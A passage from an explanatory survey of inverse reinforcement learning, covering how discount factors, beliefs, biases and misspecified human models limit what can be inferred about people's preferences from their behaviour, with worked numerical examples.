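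The discount factor is the easiest of these to illustrate. Suppose two people can each choose between a reward of 1 now and a different reward later. The first values the later reward at 2 and has a discount factor of 0.4, so it is worth 0.8 to them today. The second values it at 1.1 and has a discount factor of 0.9, so it is worth 0.99. Both prefer the 1, and if the first has β = 1 and the second has β = 20, they also choose it equally often, about 55% of the time. But their preferences differ. If the later reward were available today as an alternative to a reward of 1.5, the first person would usually choose it and the second usually would not.

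Magnac and Thesmar cite Manski's (1993) extreme claim that for any model of a forward-looking person, some model of a person who ignores the future completely fits the data at least as well. Rust fixed Zurcher's monthly discount factor at 0.9999. According to Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018), until recently most positive results recovered rewards by assuming everything else in the model was known.

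Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can also explain the same behaviour. A person who carries an umbrella may think rain is 80% likely and mildly dislike getting wet, or think rain is 20% likely and dislike getting wet four times as much. Economists usually assume that beliefs match the true probabilities, an assumption they call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust note that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions implicitly rely on the same assumption.

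Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs from behaviour instead, by assuming they know what people want. This works for professional tennis because almost nobody disputes that players want to win the game they are serving in. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025) made that assumption and used players' serves to estimate how they thought each serve direction would affect their chances. They concluded that the players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted.

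### Exclusion restrictions, deadlines and new environments

One way to learn the discount factor is to find something that affects a person's future rewards but not today's. Economists call the assumption that it doesn't affect today's rewards an exclusion restriction. For example, two bus drivers might do the same job but have pensions that start at different ages. If the pension doesn't change how pleasant today's shift is, a difference in when they quit shows how much they care about the future. The assumption could easily be false, since people who dislike driving may look for jobs with early pensions.

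*Identifying the Discount Factor*, an economics paper on this problem, credits Magnac and Thesmar with an early result of this type. Even a correct exclusion restriction may leave several discount factors possible. Suppose the data show that a person is indifferent to a deal that gives them 0.72 now, takes away 1.7 next year and gives them 1 the year after. Their discount factor γ then satisfies 0.72 − 1.7γ + γ² = 0, which is true for both γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9.

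Another common remedy is to fix the reward of one action, called an anchor action. The assumed reward is most believable when the action ends the person's involvement. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust discuss, studied readers of serial fiction and set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. This let them separate how much readers enjoyed a chapter from how much they looked forward to the next one.

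Machine-learning researchers have worked more on observing the same person in several environments. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that behaviour in a suitable set of environments can determine an optimal agent's rewards up to scale and a constant, provided the rewards depend only on the state. For softmax behaviour, Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are typically enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. The effects of actions must differ sufficiently between the environments, and the observer must know the discount factors.

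In the student example, let r be the reward for an evening's study and E the reward for passing the exam. Going out has a reward of zero, σ is 1, and the student passes only by studying that evening.

| Environment | Evenings spent studying | Log-odds of studying | What the log-odds equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exam | 27% | −1 | r |
| Exam result one day later | 88% | 2 | r + γE |
| Exam result two days later | 80% | 1.4 | r + γ²E |

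The first row shows that the student dislikes studying. Subtracting it from the other two gives γE = 3 and γ²E = 2.4, so the discount factor γ is 0.8 and the value of passing E is 3.75. Without the last row, the observer could not have separated γ from E.

Small errors in the data can change the estimated discount factor considerably. If the observer recorded 84% in the last row instead of 80%, the estimate would rise to 0.89, and at 76% it would fall to 0.72. Cao and colleagues warn that their result is only as stable as the system of equations behind it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when two environments are enough, but Rawat and Rust cite later work showing that with limited data, meeting such conditions does not guarantee accurate reward estimates.

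Observing a person as a deadline approaches can provide some of the information that observing them in a second environment would. Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kim and colleagues (2021), showed that if a person's rewards stay the same from day to day, the changes in their behaviour as the deadline approaches can determine those rewards up to a constant. The observer must know what the outcome at the deadline is worth to the person, and the person's actions must lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

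All these methods assume that one planner and one reward function produce all the observed behaviour. In the student example, this means that the student dislikes study equally in all three environments and never studies out of habit. Observing more environments cannot confirm this assumption, but it can help someone who already accepts the softmax model find which rewards fit the behaviour.

### People whose plans change

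The student also discounts exponentially, so each extra day of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting often describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterwards have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile to someone who has not yet joined, because its value is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

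Exponential discounting is the only kind that always avoids this conflict. For anyone who discounts differently, the planner has to include some way of handling it. Three people with the same reward function and the same discounting can behave differently: a resolute person joins the gym and exercises as planned, a naive person joins but then goes home, and a sophisticated person foresees going home and never joins.

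This makes preferences harder to infer. Suppose a sophisticated person never joins the gym. If the benefits are worth 30 to them, they would like to exercise but don't trust themselves to do it. If the benefits are worth only 20, the plan is worth about −2.3 to them and they don't want to join. An offer to lock them into the plan would help the first person and harm the second, though both behave identically. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that IRL cannot recover enough about the rewards of noisy versions of such agents to identify the optimal policy.

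Modelling Alice as a hyperbolic discounter kept the computer from inferring the wrong preferences with high confidence, but Skalse and Abate's result shows that this more realistic model also leaves more of the reward function undetermined.

### Choices that may be mistakes

Someone who joins a gym but then goes home instead of exercising has made a mistake by at least one standard. Behavioural welfare economists try to judge what is good for people who choose inconsistently, and their methods differ mainly in how much they assume about such mistakes.

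Bernheim and Rangel (2009) assume very little. In their approach, one option is unambiguously better than another for a person if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a café customer chooses tea over coffee when tea is at the top of the menu and coffee over tea when coffee is at the top, and never chooses juice when either is available. Tea and coffee are then both better than juice, but neither is ranked above the other. To rank them, an economist has to discard some of the choices, for instance because there is evidence that the customer misread one of the menus. The more inconsistent a person's choices are, the fewer pairs of options an economist can rank with this method.

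Rubinstein and Salant (2012) start instead from a theory of how circumstances distort choice. The economist keeps every candidate for the true ranking that could have produced all the observed rankings under that theory. If the top of the menu can raise a drink by at most one place, the customer may truly prefer either tea or coffee, as in Bernheim and Rangel's approach. If the economist makes the stronger assumption that position matters only for coffee, the same observations imply that the true ranking must put tea first.

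A fairly modest assumption about attention can reveal some of a person's preferences. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) studies people who choose the best option they notice but do not notice everything. It assumes that removing an option a person had not noticed does not change what they notice. Suppose a diner picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and curry. Offered only two dishes, the diner picks soup over salad, salad over curry, and curry over soup. No ranking fits these circular choices if the diner notices everything. But the diner switches from soup to curry when salad is removed from the full menu. Under the paper's assumption, the diner must therefore have noticed the salad and preferred the soup. This leaves the three of six possible rankings that put soup above salad.

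The inference is valid only if all errors come from inattention. If the salad made the soup look better by comparison, we couldn't tell from the switch which of the two the diner prefers.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences if economists are willing to assume that people don't care about certain things. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times, and someone would rather have £10 if the next toss is tails than £11 if it is heads. If they care about the money and not about the coin, they must think tails is more likely, which is a mistake. As with the tennis players, an assumption about what people want lets us infer what they believe. The assumption is safe for coins but much less so for a bet on the person's own football team, because they may care who wins.

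Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question whether there is always a true preference to find. They argue that much of behavioural welfare economics treats each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices. In their example, a cafeteria customer takes cake if it is at the front of the counter and fruit otherwise. They argue that someone with the same feelings but unlimited attention, knowledge and reasoning ability might still want cake more when it is at the front, and would make no error of reasoning by acting on that desire. Removing the customer's limitations therefore need not leave a single preference between cake and fruit.

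A reward function that gives cake a higher reward when it is at the front describes the customer consistently, but it does not settle where the cafeteria should put the cake. The customer's choices under each arrangement show only how they compare the foods within it, and the value of one arrangement relative to the other is one of the free numbers in Cao and colleagues' formula. To reveal that value, the customer would have to choose between arrangements, and they might do that inconsistently too. The objection is weaker for errors of fact, because a person who thinks a coin is due to land tails is mistaken whether or not they have an inner rational agent.

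### Response times and verbal reports

Decision times are also evidence of preferences, because people tend to decide faster when they like one option much more than the other. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) use this in *Time Will Tell* to avoid assuming a particular form of noise. In their model, a person acts on the true difference in value between the options plus noise that averages zero, and decides faster when this sum is further from zero in either direction.

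Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 60 days out of 100 and the coast road on the rest. This alone does not show that the driver prefers the motorway, because a weak preference for it on those 60 days could be outweighed by a strong preference for the coast road on the other 40. Decision times can help if the driver decides faster when the preference is stronger. If the driver chose the motorway at least as often as the coast road among the decisions faster than each possible cut-off, then each preference for the coast road is matched by one at least as strong for the motorway, and the driver must like the motorway at least as much overall. If the driver chose the coast road more often at any cut-off, the test is inconclusive.

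The test replaces an assumption about noise with the assumption that faster decisions reflect stronger preferences, which habit can violate. The commuter who takes the motorway out of habit but prefers the coast road probably decides very quickly, so the test would wrongly indicate a strong preference for the motorway.

Verbal reports can supply some of the numbers that can't be inferred from choices. Manski (2004) argued that economists should ask people how likely they think various outcomes are, instead of assuming rational expectations. If the person with the umbrella says whether they think the probability of rain is 20% or 80%, the observer can work out how much they mind getting wet. The observer still has to interpret the answer, but trusting it requires a weaker assumption about honesty and self-knowledge than trusting an answer to "What do you really want?"

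How people speak may also be informative. In *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed speech from 400 older adults in Hong Kong describing how they would walk round a supermarket to buy the ingredients for a dish. Their model gives each person one number for how reliably they choose better actions and four for effort, based on how long they spoke, how much they said, how often they exchanged turns with the assessor, and how long they paused. In a test on partly simulated data, the researchers matched two groups on overall summaries such as total speaking time. The model's five numbers separated the groups almost perfectly, while the summaries did no better than chance. The simulated data came from the model, so the test shows that the method can recover these differences when the model is right.

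Kang and colleagues fixed the reward function in advance, because the assessor had told everyone what to buy. Their evidence is therefore about how people plan and carry out a task. A system that did not know the shopping list would have to infer it from the same words and pauses.

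## How much error in the human model can be tolerated

Most identifiability results assume that the human model is exactly right, which is never true in practice. It therefore matters how much a slightly wrong model distorts the inferred preferences. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the preferences, better models of people will steadily improve the inferences, but if a tiny error can cause a huge one, even a very accurate model could still lead to badly wrong preferences. Two groups of researchers have studied this mathematically and reached almost opposite conclusions.

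### Where human models go wrong

Steinhardt and Evans describe three likely sources of error. A system can be wrong about a person's actions, for example by treating the pilot's reflex as a choice. It can be wrong about the person's information. If a driver takes the long way round because she hasn't heard that the bridge has reopened, the system may conclude that she enjoys the drive. It can also misread a long-term plan and conclude that someone who spends 99 days on boring work likes the work.

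A related error is to be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a traveller takes the train ten times, and a system must infer whether she cares about speed or price. If she cares about speed, the plane is worth 2 to her, the train 1 and the coach 0. If she cares about price, the plane is worth 0, the train 1 and the coach 2. She chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. There are no flights on her route, so she can choose only the train or the coach.

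| Options the system assumes | Chance of taking the train if she cares about speed | Chance if she cares about price | Conclusion after ten train journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, coach | 73% | 27% | Speed, by about 22,000 to 1 |
| Plane, train | 27% | 73% | Price, by about 22,000 to 1 |
| Plane, train, coach | 24% | 24% | None |

The system in the second row has the right formula and β, but it would start booking her on the coach. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, which Skalse and Abate cite, and found that they can be catastrophic.

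### A bound on the error

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether the error in the human model limits how large the error in the inferred rewards can be. They describe the reward function by one or more numbers, θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The system chooses the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its human model. The error in the inferred rewards is the squared distance between this θ and the true one.

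They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a)),

where p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a and q(a) is the probability in the model. The divergence is zero when the two agree. If a commuter takes the motorway on 88% of evenings and the model predicts 80%, it is about 0.02.

Their Theorem 2, which applies to continuous actions such as how far to turn a steering wheel, is discouraging. For any set of observations, any human model and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person whose divergence from the model stays within the limit in every state, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half of the largest possible.

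The proof constructs this person based on the observations. It starts with the assumed model and a true θ far from the one the system will infer. For that θ only, it adds a narrow spike of extra probability at each observed action. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a low θ means they prefer low numbers. This person has a low θ but greatly overvalues a tiny range of numbers next to 1. The system sees them pick 1 and infers a high θ.

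Such a person would hardly ever pick a number in that range. If the spike makes those numbers a billion times more likely than the model predicts, the person can pick one only about once in a thousand tries at a divergence of 0.02. The theorem requires each observed action to be the person's most likely one, but when actions are continuous, the most likely point can lie in a range the person almost never chooses. Hong and colleagues accept that the construction is adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

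Theorem 3 is their reason for optimism. It assumes that both the person's policy and the human model are strongly log-concave, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Each action then points towards a single region of θ. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, raising the reward for chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

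expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the average is over the states that the person visits. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.08, which corresponds to a typical error of up to 0.28 in θ. That is modest if θ is the value of a goal worth 3, but large if θ is a position on a scale from 0 to 1.

The commuter with a habit shows how the two errors grow together. This commuter prefers the coast road by 1 and has β = 2, but sometimes takes the motorway out of habit. The system assumes Boltzmann rationality and knows the correct β.

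| Evenings governed by habit | Motorway overall | Divergence | Inferred preference for the coast road (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 47% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 56% | 0.56 | −0.12 |

The inferred preference becomes less accurate gradually. If the system considers only preferences between −1 and 1, the model's c is 0.42. At 10% habit, the bound on the squared error is 0.15, and the actual squared error is 0.11. The theorem does not strictly cover this commuter, because a habit makes the commuter's own policy violate log-concavity, but the bound still holds here.

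The bound weakens quickly as choices become more predictable, because a person who nearly always picks the same option reveals little about how strongly they prefer it. If the possible preferences also include ones strong enough to produce the same choice 99% of the time, c falls to about 0.04, and the bound for a divergence of 0.02 rises from about 0.1 to about 1.

Log-concavity can also fail in simple situations without any habit. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where moving up from the centre is the best action if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if θ is between 4 and 6. An upward move is therefore evidence for both ranges, and a small error in the model could shift the system's estimate of θ from one to the other.

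### How tight the bound is for particular biases

To apply Theorem 3 to a particular bias, one has to know how much divergence the bias causes. For a person whose discount factor is γ₁ and a model that assumes γ₂, Corollary 5 gives

average divergence ≤ 2|A|R |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, the limit is 80. This says almost nothing, since a model that gives each of the four actions at least a 1% chance cannot have a divergence above 4.6. To bring the limit down to 0.02 with both discount factors near 0.9, they would have to agree to within 0.000025.

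The actual divergence may be far smaller. Suppose someone can have 0.5 now or 1 after ten steps, and β = 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 they wait 46% of the time, while a model with a discount factor of 0.95 predicts 52%. The divergence is only 0.008. A similar corollary covers people with false beliefs about the effects of their actions, and it has the same weakness for people who care about the distant future. These corollaries show that the error shrinks to zero as the model improves, but experiments are needed to determine whether it is small for a realistic bias.

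### Tests on a grid and in a landing game

Hong and colleagues first simulated people crossing a small grid towards a goal. On the way there is lava, which gives no reward, and a waypoint where the person can stop for a reward of 1. Each move has a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The system is given all the rewards except the goal's, which is 3, and models the person as noisily optimal.

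In one version, the simulated people underestimated the chance of a wrong move, so they headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safer. In another, they discounted future rewards too heavily and tended to stop at the waypoint. In all three grid layouts, the error in the inferred value rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the player flew. Some simulated players underestimated the power they needed to move sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. The error again rose gradually with the divergence.

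The researchers then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate their combined data. People tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A system that assumed near-optimal play could therefore mistake the crash site for the intended landing site. As the researchers improved the system's human model by gradually mixing in more of the imitation policy, the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

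This supports the optimistic view, but the test was fairly easy. Mixing in the imitation policy moves the model directly towards the right answer. Someone who builds a human model from psychological findings has no such policy to mix in, and correcting one bias may make the model less accurate overall if that bias had been cancelling out another. The imitation policy also combines ten people into one player, so the test does not show what happens when a model fits some people better than others. The system also had to infer only a single number in every experiment.

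### Which errors the standard models tolerate

The other group allows the reward to be any function of the state, the action and the state that follows, which gives 300 unknown numbers in the toy world of ten states and three actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which planners a person could have without misleading a system that assumes a particular human model. They call the model robust to a planner if every reward function that the system could infer from a person with that planner is equivalent to the true one. The system must also infer an equivalent reward function when the model is correct, and the model must allow every policy that the planner could produce.

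They use two standards of equivalence between the inferred and true rewards. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The maximum-entropy model in the table is Ziebart's, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

| Human model | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
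|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. Habit causes a more serious error. Until habit governs about 43% of evenings, the commuter still takes the coast road more often than the motorway, and the system correctly infers that the coast road is better. Beyond that point, it infers the opposite and no longer meets the weaker standard. The Boltzmann model can therefore tolerate many mistakes, provided that no mistake is more common than the right choice.

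A system may need to infer more than a person's best action. Suppose a commuter takes the motorway half the time, the coast road 30% of the time and a village road 20% of the time, but prefers the village road to the coast road. A system that ranks the roads by how often the commuter takes them will correctly infer that the motorway is best, but if the motorway closes, it will send the commuter along the coast.

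The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy formulas look almost identical, but using one in place of the other can reverse an inferred preference. The commuter in the earlier example can drive home through a district with two equally good roads or a district with one. If the single road is better by 0.1, a maximum-entropy commuter with σ = 1 still chooses the two-road district 64% of the time, because it offers more ways to act randomly. A system that uses Ramachandran and Amir's Boltzmann formula would infer that the two-road district is better.

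In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced exact equivalence with a measure of distance so that they could distinguish small errors from large ones. They use a STARC metric, which removes any differences that never affect how policies rank, scales both reward functions to the same size, and then compares them. A distance of 0 means the reward functions rank all policies identically, and a distance of 1 means the reward functions are opposites. At 0.5, the two reward functions, viewed as arrows, are 60 degrees apart.

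It follows that the Boltzmann model keeps the error below a given distance if and only if the person behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward function is within that distance of the true one. At 10% habit, the commuter behaves like someone with a slightly weaker preference for the coast road, and at 50% like someone who prefers the motorway. The condition does not show which real biases satisfy it, and Skalse and Abate call it opaque, so they examine some common errors separately.

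### A slightly wrong discount factor

In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that the standard models tolerate no error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of outcomes if the inferred rewards must have exactly the right optimal policies. They wrote that a nearly correct discount factor would "presumably" lead to nearly correct results, but a year later they proved that this is not guaranteed. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards can be 0.5 or more, unless actions in the environment make no difference to what happens next.

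The office example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a person who goes in gets a reward r₁ on arrival and r₂ one step later, whatever they do there, while staying at home is worth 0. The true rewards are r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, so going in is worth 1. The person's discount factor is 0.9, but the system assumes 0.91. From how often the person goes in, it works out that

r₁ + 0.91 r₂ = 1.

The true rewards satisfy this equation, but so do r₁ = −909 and r₂ = 1,000. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, those rewards would make going in worth −909 + 900 = −9. If the system inferred them and later corrected its discount factor, it would conclude that the person should stay at home. The same mistake is possible with a better initial guess. If the system assumes 0.901, the rewards r₁ = −9,009 and r₂ = 10,000 fit the behaviour, and they also make going in worth −9 at a discount factor of 0.9.

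The cause is that reward can be moved from one moment to another, so behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward function even when the model is correct. The candidate reward functions all have the same best policies in the environment where the system observed the person, but only if the discount factor is right.

The practical risk is smaller than the theorem might suggest if the system uses the same wrong discount factor to infer the rewards and to act on them. In the example, it would still value going in at 1, because the two errors cancel. For the Boltzmann model, this cancellation always preserves the best actions as long as the environment stays the same, but a main reason to infer preferences is to deal with environments that change.

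Limiting the size of the rewards also helps. If r₁ and r₂ must both lie between −10 and 10, every solution to the equation makes going in worth between 0.9 and 1.1 to the person. But some solutions within the limit would still reverse a weak preference, for example if going in were really worth only 0.05.

Skalse and Abate considered whether milder assumptions would be enough. One is to assume only that the person's true rewards are reasonable. This helps little, because the system cannot tell any reward function, however reasonable, apart from some very different ones. Another is to assume only that the algorithm favours some rewards over others, for example by choosing the smallest ones that fit. They argue that this also helps little, because the range of rewards that fit is so wide that whichever one the algorithm chooses will be far from some of the possible true ones.

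Restricting both the true and the inferred rewards can make some errors in the human model tolerable. In an extreme case from the 2023 paper, only one transition between states has any reward. There is then never a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, and an error in it can be harmless. Skalse and Abate warn that such restrictions are hard to choose, because the true reward function has to satisfy them too.

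Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors in the probabilities of outcomes, including cases where the person's beliefs are slightly false. Suppose a road is clear on 90% of evenings and jammed on 10%. The person's choices depend only on the average reward, so a large reward for a jam can cancel a large penalty for a clear road. If the system's estimate of the chance of a jam is slightly wrong, rewards that cancel under that estimate may not cancel for the person. Skalse and Abate mention an algorithm by Viano and colleagues (2021) designed to reduce the damage from such errors.

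### Small errors in the observed behaviour

Skalse and Abate also studied cases where the person's policy differs very slightly from the model's prediction. These include any misspecification with a small effect on behaviour, as well as errors from estimating a policy with limited data. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous human model, meaning one in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, can guarantee accurate rewards in these cases. The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are both continuous.

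The proof uses people who are almost indifferent. With β = 1, a commuter who prefers the motorway by 0.01 takes it on 50.25% of evenings, and one who prefers the coast road by 0.01 takes the motorway on 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. The STARC distance between these two reward functions is 1, the largest possible, because the metric scales up small rewards before comparing them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, and suggest setting a minimum size for the rewards that a system considers.

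How serious this is depends on why the commuter's choices are so evenly balanced. A commuter who barely cares which road they take loses very little if the system picks the wrong one. But someone who cares a great deal and is very unreliable can also choose almost at random, and could lose a lot if the system reversed their preference. Setting a minimum size for rewards would help only if the designer also knew roughly how reliable people are.

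### Why the two groups disagree

The two groups measure error differently. The two nearly indifferent commuters are almost identical by Hong and colleagues' measure, with a squared distance of 0.0004, but opposites by Skalse and Abate's. Skalse and Abate object that the plain distance between two reward functions can be tiny when they rank every policy in opposite orders and huge when they rank them identically. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that more robust measures exist, but they compare rewards directly because the system may have to act in an unknown environment, and some environments could magnify any small disagreement.

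Similar disagreements had come up in statistics. Hong and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Owhadi and colleagues, in which two similar models lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, and a 2020 result by Sprungk, in which inference is stable when the distance between models is measured differently.

More importantly, the two groups differ in how much they assume about the rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that a single θ fits the data best, an assumption they call "rather strong", and their experiments leave only one number unknown. In the grid, the values of the waypoint (1) and the lava (0) are given to the system, so it cannot add a large reward at one moment and subtract it at another. Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions fit equally well in most real cases, and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds.

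The office example leads to either conclusion, depending on what the system knows about r₂. Suppose r₁ is 1, as before, and the system knows that r₂ is 2. Going in is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the person. A system that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers that r₁ = 2.8 − 0.91 × 2 = 0.98, an error of 0.02. If it assumes 0.901, the error falls to 0.002. This is the gradual improvement that Hong and colleagues describe. If r₂ could be anything, the extreme solutions return and Skalse and Abate's result applies.

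However, the system cannot confirm r₂ from this single choice, so the value has to come from another source. Suppose the designer has fixed r₂ at 2 but it is really 4. Going in is then worth 4.6 to the person, and the system infers that r₁ is 2.78 instead of 1. This error is about 90 times as large as the error from the wrong discount factor. A designer who limits the possible rewards to tolerate mistakes about the planner therefore becomes more exposed to mistakes about the rewards.

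A small family of rewards also makes it easier to detect that the model is wrong. The Boltzmann model with unrestricted rewards can reproduce any policy that takes every action at least occasionally, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. A model with only one unknown number cannot reproduce most policies, so a poor fit is a sign that something is wrong. This check is not fully reliable, since the wrong value of r₂ in the office example fits the one observed choice perfectly. Hong and colleagues warn that if someone relies on their bound when its conditions do not hold, the inferred rewards could be catastrophically wrong without anyone knowing.

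## Computer experiments with biased and learned planners

Theorems about misspecification cover every possible person, including strange ones, so they don't show how much error an ordinary bias causes. Researchers have studied this with simulated people. They write a program that acts on a reward function and a bias they choose, give a record of its behaviour to an IRL algorithm, and check how much of the hidden reward function the algorithm recovers. In some experiments they write the bias into the algorithm's model of the person by hand, and in others the algorithm has to learn it.

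### Temptation on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs to the Boltzmann model. Their simulated person walks around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant at first and regretted afterwards.

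Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, while a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 0 on arrival and 14 one step later. A doughnut shop is two steps from the start. The short route to the café takes five steps and passes another branch of the same shop after three. A longer route takes seven steps and avoids that branch. Discounting is hyperbolic with k = 1, as in the gym example.

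| Where the person is | Nearest doughnut shop | Branch on the short route | Café by the short route | Café by the longer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Outside the branch | – | 6.0 | 3.5 | – |

A naive person sets out for the café by the short route, because 2.0 is the highest value in the first row. The doughnut is worth more to them than the café once they are outside the branch, so they go in. A sophisticated person foresees that the short route will end in a doughnut, which is worth only 0.9 when judged from the starting point, so they take the longer route.

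The naive person's walk is hard to explain without this bias. Someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearest shop, and someone who wanted the café would have reached it. The algorithm of Evans and colleagues therefore infers that the person either chooses very randomly or is naive. If they are naive, and the observer knows what doughnuts are worth to them, the café meal must be worth between 9.3 and 24. Below 9.3 they would have gone to the nearest doughnut shop, and above 24 they would have walked past the branch.

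If the longer route passes a noodle shop that has closed, the sophisticated person may instead have taken the detour because they wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure. The algorithm compares such explanations by assigning probabilities to combinations of rewards, beliefs, discounting and noise. The additions to the human model are small. A simplified program for the naive planner, without the false beliefs, takes about twenty lines of code.

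In a test with three recorded trips, the simulated person eats doughnuts twice and takes the long route to the café once. Evans and colleagues' algorithm gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise. The researchers also showed the trips to 50 people, and 54% (±7 percentage points) thought the person preferred the café. Both figures are close to an even split, so they are weak evidence for any particular preference, but they suggest that neither the algorithm nor the people simply counted choices.

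### False beliefs about what actions do

People can also be wrong about the effects of their own actions. For example, they tend to underestimate inertia, which makes unfamiliar vehicles hard to control. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that such a person acts near-optimally given their beliefs about those effects. Their algorithm first finds the beliefs that would make the person's actions sensible on tasks with known goals, then uses those beliefs to infer the person's goals on other tasks.

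Suppose someone is steering a toy boat and thinks each tap of a button moves it two metres, when it moves only one. They are asked to reach a buoy ten metres away, so they tap five times, and the boat stops halfway. Since the goal is known, the system can infer the false belief from the five taps. If the person later taps three times towards an unknown goal, the system can infer that they are aiming for a point six metres away. An IRL algorithm that assumed correct beliefs would infer a goal three metres away.

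Even when a person's goals are known, several sets of beliefs can fit the same actions. If the person has only ever steered towards one buoy, their behaviour fits the belief that every button press leads straight to that buoy. Reddy and colleagues reduce this problem by using several training tasks and assuming that people only expect outcomes that some available action could produce. In a simulated grid, both measures made the inferred beliefs more accurate, and an IRL algorithm that used those beliefs recovered rewards that the standard algorithm got wrong. Their method can in principle infer beliefs when the rewards are also unknown, but they found that this usually made the problem too hard.

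They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues used. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) extended this approach to people and animals who cannot see everything they need to know. In the task, a target like a firefly flashes briefly in a virtual world, and the player must travel to where it was and stop. Players cannot sense their own movement exactly, so they must keep estimating where they are. The researchers first trained neural networks to play well under many assumptions about the controls and the noise. They then looked for the assumptions that best explained a particular player's movements.

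With simulated players, the method recovered the correct assumptions in almost all cases, within the margin of error for the limited data. It also tracked where the players believed they were from moment to moment. But every simulated player was a near-optimal planner of the kind the method assumes, and the method had to estimate only two or three numbers about movement and noise. Daptardar and colleagues note that a good fit to real behaviour would not show that the player is this kind of planner.

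Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs stay the same. This is reasonable for someone who has practised a little and still finds the controls awkward, but a beginner's beliefs change as they play. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning to act well. They consider people whose average regret shrinks towards zero and people whose behaviour gradually approaches the Boltzmann formula. In each case they prove either that some inference algorithms have guaranteed accuracy or that no such guarantee is possible. Assuming that average regret shrinks towards zero is fairly weak, since it allows someone to keep making mistakes forever as long as the mistakes become rare enough.

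### Plans built from familiar routines

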